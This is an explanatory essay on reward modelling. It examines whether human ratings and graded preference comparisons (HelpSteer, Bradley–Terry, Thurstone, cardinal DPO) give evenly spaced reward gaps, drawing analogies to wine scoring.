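Neither z-scores nor PEBS can repair uneven spacing, because both adjust scores linearly, which preserves the ratios between gaps. For the unevenly spaced rater in the first section, the second gap was six times the first in quality but only twice the first in score. Changing the centre and spread of that rater's scores would leave the second score gap at twice the first.

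Calibration questions don't solve this problem either. Suppose one person reports q²/100 for a wine of quality q, and another reports 20 + 0.6 × q²/100. A straight line converts the first person's answers exactly into the second's, yet both people stretch the top of the scale. Benjamin and colleagues note that straight-line conversions between people don't imply that anyone's reports are linear, and Kaiser lists this as a separate unsolved problem. Quantile mapping can bend one rater's scale to match another's, but if both scales have the same bend, the bend will remain.

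## Ratings and graded comparisons as training targets

Uneven steps in people's ratings carry over into any reward model trained on them. Graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "much better" raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide how large a difference in reward each phrase represents.

### Predicting the rating itself

The chip company Nvidia has published several datasets for training reward models on ratings. Annotators for the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, then rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept these five qualities and a scale from 0 to 4, and collected ratings for 21,362 responses, two for each prompt. The reward model learns to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error:

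loss = (predicted rating − human rating)²

When a model can't distinguish between some answers, it minimizes squared error by predicting their average rating. Answers rated 2 half the time and 4 the other half therefore get the same reward as answers always rated 3. This is right only if the difference in quality between 2 and 3 equals the difference between 3 ("mostly helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful"), so squared-error regression treats ratings as cardinal.

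Combining several qualities into one reward relies on equal steps even more heavily. For some of their training, Wang, Dong and colleagues used this sum:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

With these weights, one extra point for correctness makes up for losing almost 1.8 points for coherence, wherever on the two scales the changes occur. The weights were chosen because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better response the higher reward, so the benchmark tests only the order of the responses, although the weights determine how many points on one scale make up for a point lost on another.

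The same paper claims that regression produces rewards that can be compared across prompts. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so a model fitted to comparisons would fit the data equally well if 10 were added to every reward for one prompt. With ratings, according to the paper, a response rated 4 on one prompt is better than a response rated 2 on another. That is true only if annotators hold responses to different requests to the same standard. Jancis Robinson scores each wine against its peers, and annotators may likewise use "perfectly helpful" to mean perfect for that kind of request.

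### Spread and agreement in the HelpSteer data

Helpfulness ratings are spread more widely across their scale than wine scores are. In HelpSteer2, they average 2.87 with a standard deviation of 1.27, which is 32% of the length of the scale, compared with 7% for Robert Parker's Bordeaux scores. If annotators had used all five ratings equally often, HelpSteer2's standard deviation would be only a little larger, at 1.41.

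Coherence ratings are more like wine scores, bunched near the top of the scale. Their average is 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65. If the ratings are whole numbers, those two figures imply that between 69% and 74% of them were 4s. The same calculation for helpfulness gives a range of 31% to 54%.

The responses probably account for much of this difference. Most of the models that wrote them could produce coherent text, but they differed more in accuracy. Wang, Dong and colleagues used models ranging from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, added some human-written answers, and always paired responses from different sources. The original HelpSteer took all its responses from one model, and its helpfulness ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.98. More varied responses seem to have widened the spread, as the account of range restriction would predict.

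Range restriction also helps explain why coherence predicts helpfulness less well in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the standard deviation of coherence fell from 0.77 to 0.65. By the formula for range restriction, the smaller spread alone would lower the correlation to about 0.57, which accounts for roughly half of the drop.

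Annotators agreed much less about coherence (kappa 0.43) than about helpfulness (0.79), but they judged both with similar precision. The kappas and standard deviations imply that the noise in one annotator's rating was about 0.5 to 0.6 points for each quality. This noise lowered kappa more for coherence because most responses deserved nearly the same coherence rating.

These kappas weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose this version because the ratings are ordinal, but squaring the differences treats adjacent ratings as equally far apart.

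Much of the final agreement on helpfulness also comes from filtering. Agreement was 0.465 in the initial collection and rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar ratings out of as many as five. Dropping prompts where the remaining ratings differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. By then the team and its contractor had excluded about half of all annotations, so agreement between two new annotators would probably be lower than 0.791.

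### When the same people rate and compare

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released comparisons that annotators had made alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After rating both responses to a prompt, each annotator had to choose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

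The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed. The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings. Of the "much better" preferences, 93.4% corresponded to a difference of 3 or 4 points, while 58% of the slight preferences corresponded to a difference of one point. This gives some support for using the sizes of gaps between ratings. However, the annotators had just rated the same two responses, so some may have chosen the preference label to match their ratings. A correlation can also be high when the steps on a scale are considerably uneven.

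Ratings and comparisons differed most when two responses had the same rating. In 45.5% of those pairs, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that comparisons can distinguish responses that get the same score on a five-point scale, as we would expect if rounding had hidden small differences.

The 45.5% is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the processing can make random choices look like a consistent preference. The team collected three to five judgements, kept the three most similar, averaged them and rounded the result. If three annotators choose "slightly better" for one side or the other at random, they all agree a quarter of the time. If five do so, at least three must agree, so the three judgements kept are always unanimous. The same selection helped raise the kappa for preferences from 0.489 to 0.843.

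Training experiments give better evidence that the comparisons contain information the ratings lack. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started with a reward model already trained on the helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0% on RewardBench. After further training on pairs derived from the same ratings, it scored 92.9%; after further training on the actual comparisons instead, it scored 93.7%. The difference was larger when they trained policies directly on the two sets of pairs. On Arena Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, the policy trained on the actual comparisons scored 52.8, and the one trained on the rating-derived pairs scored 47.7.

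The opposite mismatch was less common. In 7.4% of the data, the overall comparison showed no preference even though the ratings differed by at least a point, probably because annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out.

The guidelines define the grades by the kind of difference between answers, not the amount. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of personal preference, when both answers are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other isn't. These rules should make annotators more consistent, but like James Halliday's wine labels "recommended" and "outstanding", they don't make the steps equal. An answer could be rated "much better" for avoiding an error about a film's release date or one about a drug's dose.

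Processing the comparisons then adds its own spacing between the grades. The grades run from −3 to 3 without a 0, so "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other are two units apart, the same distance as between "slightly better" and "much better" for a single response. Averaging the grades treats these distances as equal, although annotators never said they were.

### Fixed numbers for degree words

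The simplest way to use graded comparisons is to ignore the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the team behind the language model Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded comparisons given either of the others. This assumes nothing about the distance between grades, but it wastes many of the judgements.

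The Llama 2 team had instead built the grades into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With "gap" for the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, the loss is

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, and m is a margin chosen by hand for each grade. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". When m is 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

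Widening the reward gap always lowers the loss for a single pair, so the margin isn't a target. Disagreement in the data limits the gap. Suppose that among many similar pairs, 75% of the labels favour one kind of response and 25% favour the other, all at the same grade. The ordinary loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.1. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, the loss is lowest at gaps of about 1.8, 2.7 and 3.7. The steps between grades are almost equal, whatever the annotators meant by each grade.

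Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the grade instead:

loss = −m × log σ(gap)

In the same example, this leaves the best gap at 1.1 for every grade, because the multiplier applies equally to both sides. The multiplier can change the result when the grades differ. If two annotators call A slightly better and one calls B much better, B wins by a weight of 3 to 2. This is the range effect again, because one strong opinion outweighs two mild ones. The filter in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would remove such a split within a single pair, but the same split can still occur across similar pairs in a reward model's training data.

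On RewardBench, the model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7%, while the models trained with margins and with the ordinary loss both scored 91.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that margins can penalise correct predictions too heavily. If a model correctly scores a "much better" response 1 point higher, its loss is 2.13 with a margin of 3 but 0.94 with a multiplier of 3. The result suggests that strong preferences should get more weight, but it doesn't support using equally spaced margins.

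Another method turns each grade into a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a version in which the four grades stand for probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 that the response is better. The loss for a pair is lowest when σ(gap) equals the probability, which gives these gaps:

| Grade | Margin | Probability | Gap that fits the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
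| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

The probabilities are evenly spaced, but the last step in reward is 2.5 times as large as the first. So even an engineer who wants equal steps has to decide whether to make them equal in probability or in reward.

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data determine the boundaries. Their method is a relative of the ordered-probit model, applied to the difference between two rewards. The grades run from −3 (B is much better) through 0 (no preference) to 3 (A is much better), and the gap is now A's reward minus B's:

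P(grade is k or lower) = σ(c_k − gap)

Here c_k is the cut-point between grade k and the next grade up, so seven grades need six cut-points. As in the ordered-probit model, the probability of a single grade is the difference between the values for neighbouring cut-points. Suppose the cut-points are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A's reward exceeds B's by 2. The model gives a 27% chance that the annotator calls A much better, 35% for better and 20% for slightly better. The remaining 18% covers no preference and any preference for B. Training adjusts the rewards and cut-points together to make the observed grades as probable as possible.

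This method uses only the order of the grades, so renumbering them 1, 2 and 10 would not change the result, although it would with margins or multipliers. The spacing between rewards comes from the assumption that noise is logistic and has the same size for every pair. The method also gives all annotators the same cut-points, so an annotator who says "much better" freely will make the rewards look further apart.

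The learned cut-points don't show whether the annotators' grades are evenly spaced, because their spacing depends partly on the penalty an engineer chooses for large cut-points. The penalty is necessary because, if the model can place every training pair within the right grade, scaling up all the rewards and cut-points together keeps lowering the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues' plots show that without the penalty, the cut-points grew throughout training, and the outermost grew most. With a weak penalty they moved in sudden jumps before settling, and with a stronger one they settled quickly. The penalty squares each cut-point, so it pulls hardest on the outer ones and affects the final spacing.

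They found that forcing the cut-points to be symmetrical around zero usually worked better than letting each side vary. Symmetry makes "slightly better" mean the same whichever response is preferred, but it doesn't make the step from "slightly better" to "better" equal to the step from "better" to "much better".

The experiments used three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets with seven grades, HelpSteer2 and the later HelpSteer3. These are the average scores on RewardBench, in percent, with symmetrical cut-points in the last column:

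| Base model and data | Margin | Multiplier | Probability | Learned cut-points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

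Learned cut-points came first in three of the six rows and had the best overall average, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they came first in four of six. The advantage is modest, and chance may explain some of it, since all the experiments used the same random seed.

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the training labels one grade up or down. The average scores were 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%, respectively, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The average fell and then recovered as more labels were moved, which suggests that a difference of two or three points may mean little.

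They conclude that the method is robust to annotators who misplace the boundaries. But upward and downward moves were equally likely, so the errors mostly cancelled out. Annotators who all exaggerate, or who differ consistently from one another, would be a harder test.

In a test more relevant to spacing, the reward model predicted the grade itself for 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2. With learned cut-points, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to the other reward models after training, and the best results among those models were 16.1% and 48.7%.

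The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. In the full data, always predicting "no preference" would be right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time, so the alternatives did worse than a constant guess. One reason may be that training made five passes over the data, since Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had found that models fitted to comparisons overfit these data after one. Learned cut-points still beat the constant guess, which suggests that the rewards contain some information about how strong a preference is.

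Afsharrad and colleagues also report a large drop in the severity of errors. When an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average. With learned cut-points, the average was 0.50. But each figure is in the model's own units of reward, and the penalty on cut-points keeps the second model's rewards small. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten would make its errors ten times as severe by this measure without changing any ranking. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap on correct pairs would make the comparison fairer. The number of errors doesn't depend on units, and it fell from 433 to 282.

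### "Slightly better" as a share of people

Liu and colleagues propose defining the degree words numerically before anyone annotates. The guidelines would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, "the same" means 50%, and "slightly worse" means 25%. The reward model then learns from these percentages as probabilities, so "slightly better" corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10.

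For this to work, annotators must be right on average. When 80% of people prefer A and annotators can only answer "better" (1), "the same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), their average would be right if, for example, 60% said "better" and 40% said "the same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. No annotator needs to know the true share, but their errors must cancel out. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was one pound off.

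Compressed scale use would break the assumption. Suppose 95% of people prefer A, but cautious annotators always call it "slightly better". The average label is then 0.75, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.10. Adding more annotators who label this way wouldn't help. Anyone can check an ox's weight, but a developer would need to survey many people to find out whether responses labeled "slightly better" are preferred by 75% of people on average.

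The experiments don't test whether annotators can do this, because a reward model supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues took an existing set of about 80,000 pairs and had a strong reward model with 27 billion parameters estimate the probability that each response was better. They then sampled coarser labels from those probabilities in a way that kept the average right. The five-level version used 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Finally, they trained two small models on each kind of label, five times each, and tested them on RewardBench:

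| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding "the same" as an option. Going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three to five, which added "slightly better", gained less than one point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. Finer labels can therefore help when they are right on average, but on new pairs from the original dataset, all four kinds of label gave accuracies within about half a point of each other.

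The proposal also changes what a degree of preference measures, from the size of an improvement to how many people agree on it. This gives reward gaps a clear meaning that can be checked. But an answer that nearly everyone prefers because it has one fewer typo then counts as much better, however little the typo matters, while a large improvement that only 60% of people want counts as hardly better.

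### Why equal benchmark scores don't settle the matter

A defender of ratings could reply that the spacing between ratings can't be very wrong, because regression works. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best regression model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. Both used the same prompts, responses and base model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the data format and training method don't matter much, as long as the model makes full use of preference strength.

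That conclusion is reasonable for ranking, but RewardBench only checks which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher reward. Replacing every reward r with e^r would leave the score at 93.0%, even though a step from 3 to 4 would become about 20 times as large as a step from 0 to 1. Two models can therefore have the same score but completely different gaps between rewards. The team also used RewardBench to choose between versions of each model, so a difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence even about ranking.

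The available comparison of trained policies does not isolate the effect of reward spacing. A policy trained with the best comparison-based reward model scored 58.6 on Arena Hard, while one trained with an earlier regression model scored 49.3, below the 55.7 of the model both started from. But the comparison-based model also ranked responses much better, scoring 94.1% on RewardBench against 88.8%, and its policy had a second round of training. Those differences could explain the entire nine-point gap. A more informative test would use reward models that rank responses equally well and differ only in spacing.

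## What pairwise comparisons reveal about the size of a preference

Pairwise comparisons avoid differences in how raters use a scale, because raters who agree on which of two answers is better pick the same winner however they would have scored them. The spacing between rewards must then come from how often people choose each answer. The reward model gives two answers the same reward if choices split evenly, and puts them far apart if nearly everyone picks the same one. To calculate how far apart, it needs an assumption about how differences in quality affect how often people choose each answer.

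### From choices to gaps

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the usual assumption in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

The difference between A's reward and B's is Δ = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people prefer A to B. If people prefer A 73% of the time, its reward is 1.0 higher than B's. If they prefer it 99% of the time, its reward is 4.6 higher.

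Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, spell out what this formula assumes about people. Each response has a true quality, and each annotator misjudges it by some personal amount. The formula holds if the difference between an annotator's two errors follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal curve with heavier tails. If the difference follows a normal curve instead, the probability becomes Φ(Δ), with the same Φ as in the ordered-probit model, and the same choices imply different gaps:

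| Share preferring A | Logistic gap | Normal gap | Logistic gap ÷ gap at 73% | Normal gap ÷ gap at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two models use different units, so only the ratios in the last two columns are comparable. These ratios are nearly equal up to 90% and then diverge. The rewards are therefore cardinal only if the noise has the shape the model assumes, and the shape matters most for the largest gaps. Sun and colleagues prefer the logistic curve for its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

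In principle, data could show which curve is right, because the gap between answers A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 73% of choices favour A over B and 73% favour B over C, the logistic model predicts that 88% will favour A over C, and the normal model predicts 89%. A researcher would need about 4,000 comparisons of A and C to estimate that share with a standard error of half a percentage point.

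Preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses. Chatbot Arena can estimate its ratings of whole models well because, by 2024, it had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, as Sun and colleagues point out, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so the reward model has to generalise across pairs. If annotators chose the more accurate answer in 90% of many similar pairs, the model learns a reward gap of about 2.2 for all of them, although no single pair was compared often enough to measure a 90% preference.

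Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate. Mistaking a true share of 50% for 51% changes the estimated gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.7. If nobody in the data chose the worse kind of answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the gap the model learns depends on when training stops and how strongly the engineers penalise large rewards.

### What the unit measures

In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. The gap measures how reliably people tell two answers apart, which need not match how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two pairs of answers. The worse answer has an obvious spelling error in one pair and contains dangerous medical advice in the other. Nearly everyone would choose correctly in both, so the model would assign the two improvements the same size.

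The psychologist Louis Thurstone defended a unit of this kind in the 1920s. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* treats the perceived value of an item as something that varies from one occasion to the next. If the two items' values vary independently, the law says that

distance between two items = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two perceived values, and x is the point on a standard normal curve that matches the share of judgements favouring one item. If 71% favour it, x is 0.55.

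No instrument measures the excellence of an essay, so a unit for it has to come from the judgements themselves. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* proposes using the spread of an item's perceived value as that unit. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that the law comes with formal checks of internal consistency. An arbitrary set of numbers would probably fail the adding-up test above, which is one of these checks, so passing it is evidence that the scores measure something.

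Thurstone also knew that equal preference shares mean equal distances only if every item has the same spread in perceived excellence. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, where B's spread is 1.5 times A's and C's is 1.5 times B's. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later offered a criterion for deciding when a set of data justifies assuming equal spreads.

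The Bradley–Terry model makes a similar simplification for every pair in a dataset, and it may fail for wine. Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so a 71% preference would mark a smaller difference between two poor wines than between two good ones. A scale built only from comparisons would therefore still be unevenly spaced.

Annotators' impressions of AI answers probably vary more for some requests than for others. Suppose they vary five times as much for poems as for solved equations. A poem that wins 73% of its comparisons then leads by five times as much as a solution that wins 73%, but the model gives both a gap of 1.

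### When the choices come from different people

If 73% of choices favor one answer, a single person may be wavering, or 27% of people may have a different taste. Most datasets mix the two. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when tastes differ, pooled choices can't identify which of two answers has the higher average reward, unless the curve relating reward gaps to choice probabilities is a straight line.

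Suppose everyone in one population prefers A to B by 0.41, while in another, 80% of people prefer A by 1.1 and 20% prefer B by 6. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins about 60% of the comparisons in both populations. Yet the average gap favours A by 0.41 in the first and B by 0.32 in the second. The probability of choosing the preferred option levels off as the gap grows, so a person with a very strong preference chooses their favourite hardly more often than someone with a fairly strong one.

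Disagreement can affect the order of the rewards too. When people differ in ways the model doesn't allow for, a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data ranks each answer by its Borda score, which is the chance that people prefer it to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. Suppose people rank three answers from best to worst as follows:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55% |
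| B, C, A | 30% |
| B, A, C | 10% |
| A, C, B | 5% |

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. Averaged over the two opponents each faces, A wins 65% of comparisons and B wins 67.5%, so B gets the higher reward. Without C in the dataset, A would have come first.

This resembles the wine whose score fell when better wines joined its flight, although here no one uses a scale. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of an answer can shift the rewards in the same way, which matters because language models often produce many versions of one idea. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. They also report that asking each annotator for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, can reveal much more about how strongly different groups feel, but only under extra assumptions about the structure of people's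 preferences.

### Ranking the wines of the 1976 Paris tasting

Wine researchers have tried the same move from scores to choices. In *Wine Stars & Bars*, Bodington (2025) argues that summed scores are a poor guide to the best wine and replaces them with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. The model gives each wine a strength and treats a judge's ranking as a series of draws. A wine's chance of being drawn first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the wines. The wine drawn first is then set aside, and the next place is drawn in the same way from the rest.

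If three wines have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that a judge ranks them in that order is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.3. With only two wines, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, and Δ is the difference between the logarithms of their strengths.

Bodington fitted the model to the white wines at the Judgment of Paris. Five of the ten show what changed:

| Wine | Sum of scores | Standard deviation | Chance of being a judge's first choice |
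|---|---|---|---|
| Chateau Montelena | 130.5 | 5.0 | 0.24 |
| Meursault Charmes | 130.5, or 126.5 in some sources | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Chalone Vineyard | 121 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| Veedercrest Vineyards | 88 | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| David Bruce | 42 | 3.0 | 0.00 |

The Californian winner drops to second place behind the Meursault, a French wine that divided the judges less, but the evidence for changing the original ranking is weak. Strengths of 0.27 and 0.24 mean that a judge would prefer the Meursault to the Californian wine only 53% of the time. Bodington's test clearly rejected the hypothesis that all ten wines were equally strong, but it doesn't establish a difference between the top two.

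David Bruce, at the bottom of the table, finished 46 points behind the next wine. The model uses only each judge's order, not the size of the gaps, so it would give the same result if every judge had placed David Bruce last by half a point. Bodington remarks that even unskilled judges would agree that pure vinegar belongs last. They might agree just as well that a decent wine with a small but obvious fault belongs last, and a ranking model could not tell that wine from the vinegar.

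### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models don't need correct gaps. A developer wants the reward model to pick out good responses, and any monotone transformation of the true reward picks out the same ones. Their requirement, which they call order consistency, is that for any two responses, the one with the higher true reward should also have the higher learned reward.

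A reward model that only needs to put responses in order doesn't have to use Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, a classifier that scores each response separately by predicting whether it won its comparison, with the classifier's confidence used as the reward. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models, two datasets, and error rates in the preference labels from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

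The experiments measured success by generating 500 responses to a prompt and selecting the one the reward model scored highest. That selection depends only on how the reward model ranked the responses, so it could not have revealed a problem with the gaps between its scores. The experiments also used other reward models in place of human annotators.

The second substitution matters more for another of their findings, that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greater when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. Comparing across prompts seems to solve range restriction, but a reward model can compare a tax answer with a poem only because it already has a number for each. Human annotators would have to work out what such a comparison means.

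Knowing the order of responses is enough when a system can choose the best response to each prompt separately. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows similarly that, in policy training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, any two reward functions with the same order lead to the same policy. Some training methods use only order even under ordinary conditions. *GOPO* (2026), for example, trains on the ranks of rewards because their sizes may be untrustworthy. But ranks cannot help when an improvement on one prompt comes at the expense of another.

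### The two-prompt proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that rankings alone can't settle such trade-offs. Suppose two developers must each choose between two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model answers a medical question better, and the second writes a better poem. One developer cares much more about the medical question, and the other about the poem.

The developers agree on which medical answer is better and which poem is better, so they would supply identical comparisons. An algorithm given only those comparisons must recommend the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too. So no method that uses only the order of preferences can find the preferred model in every case, whether it trains a separate reward model or uses direct preference optimisation (DPO).

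Another of their theorems shows that two reward functions always favour the same models if one is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Differences in reward between responses to the same prompt must therefore be in the same unit for every prompt, but the reward levels need not match across prompts. A developer needs to know whether improving the medical answer is worth more than improving the poem, but not whether the medical answer is better than the poem.

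Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run to show that training involves real trade-offs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may reflect such trade-offs, but others may come from pairs that an annotator labelled wrongly, since a model should fit wrong labels less well as it improves.

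The proof covers only comparisons in which a person always makes the same choice. If the first developer instead chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they might pick the better medical answer 99% of the time and the better poem 60% of the time, and those frequencies would reveal their priorities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that enough repeated comparisons of this kind would recover one person's rewards up to an added constant.

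Whitfill and Slocum anticipate this reply and offer three arguments against it. The spelling example is the most convincing. Both developers can see which medical answer is right, so both would choose it nearly every time, however much they cared. Their second argument, that real datasets rarely repeat a comparison, is also correct, although a reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs.

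The third argument doesn't work. The paper reports that the values people put on many improvements did not follow a logistic distribution, and it treats this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in each comparison, and the gaps across pairs can have any distribution. The model could be right about a dataset that contained only tiny improvements, or one that contained only huge ones.

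A method that can't find the better model in every case may still find it most of the time, so the proof's practical importance depends on how often such a method gets the trade-offs wrong.

### What people would pay for a better answer

To measure the size of improvements directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to choose the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In a variant, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

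Money is a useful measure of preference because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums. Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgements of how much a preference was worth in dollars, using pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They reported that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. In one pair given a high value, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In another given a low value, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the better one was more formal.

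The training method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), tries to match the stated amounts:

loss = (reward of better response − reward of worse response − stated amount)²

Ordinary DPO learns only which response won. The first experiment compared the two methods on a problem small enough for people to judge the result. Two models differed on only three prompts. Labellers chose the better response to each prompt, stated what the improvement was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall.

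CDPO picked the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO alone was right in 32 of these and DPO alone in four. In the other 12, both choices counted as correct, presumably because the labeller was indifferent. This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information that the order lacks. However, each labeller supplied both the amounts and the overall verdict, so some may have reached their verdict by adding up their own figures. The result also suggests that order alone is usually enough to identify the preferred model, at least with three prompts.

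The second experiment treated a reward model's scores as the true preferences. CDPO learned from the exact gaps between scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. The policy trained with CDPO earned 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO policy did after more than 14,000. The experiment shows how much knowing the exact gaps would help, but not whether people can supply them.

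The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real judgements:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the response that labellers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
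| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was less accurate on style and slightly more accurate on substance, a trade that someone who values substance more would want. It did not get more pairs right overall. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often than the other chatbot, but both lost almost every comparison, so the absolute difference was small. Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for any of these figures.

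CDPO's advantage also depended heavily on the setting that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point during training. On the measure weighted by stated amounts, CDPO led by about 4 points at the main setting, 5 with a tighter limit and 28 with a looser one.

Besides using different data, the two methods minimise different losses, a squared error for CDPO and a logistic loss for DPO. Some of CDPO's advantage in the second and third experiments could therefore come from the loss function and not from the sizes of the preferences. A fairer control would have used the squared error with every preference set to the same size.

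The payments were also hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ greatly. Exaggeration wouldn't matter if everyone exaggerated in the same proportion, because the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. But like the z-score correction, this assumes that all labellers care equally about good answers, and it can't correct uneven spacing within a labeller's scale. A labeller who never goes above $5, even for a dangerous error, compresses the most important gaps in dollars just as a critic does in points.

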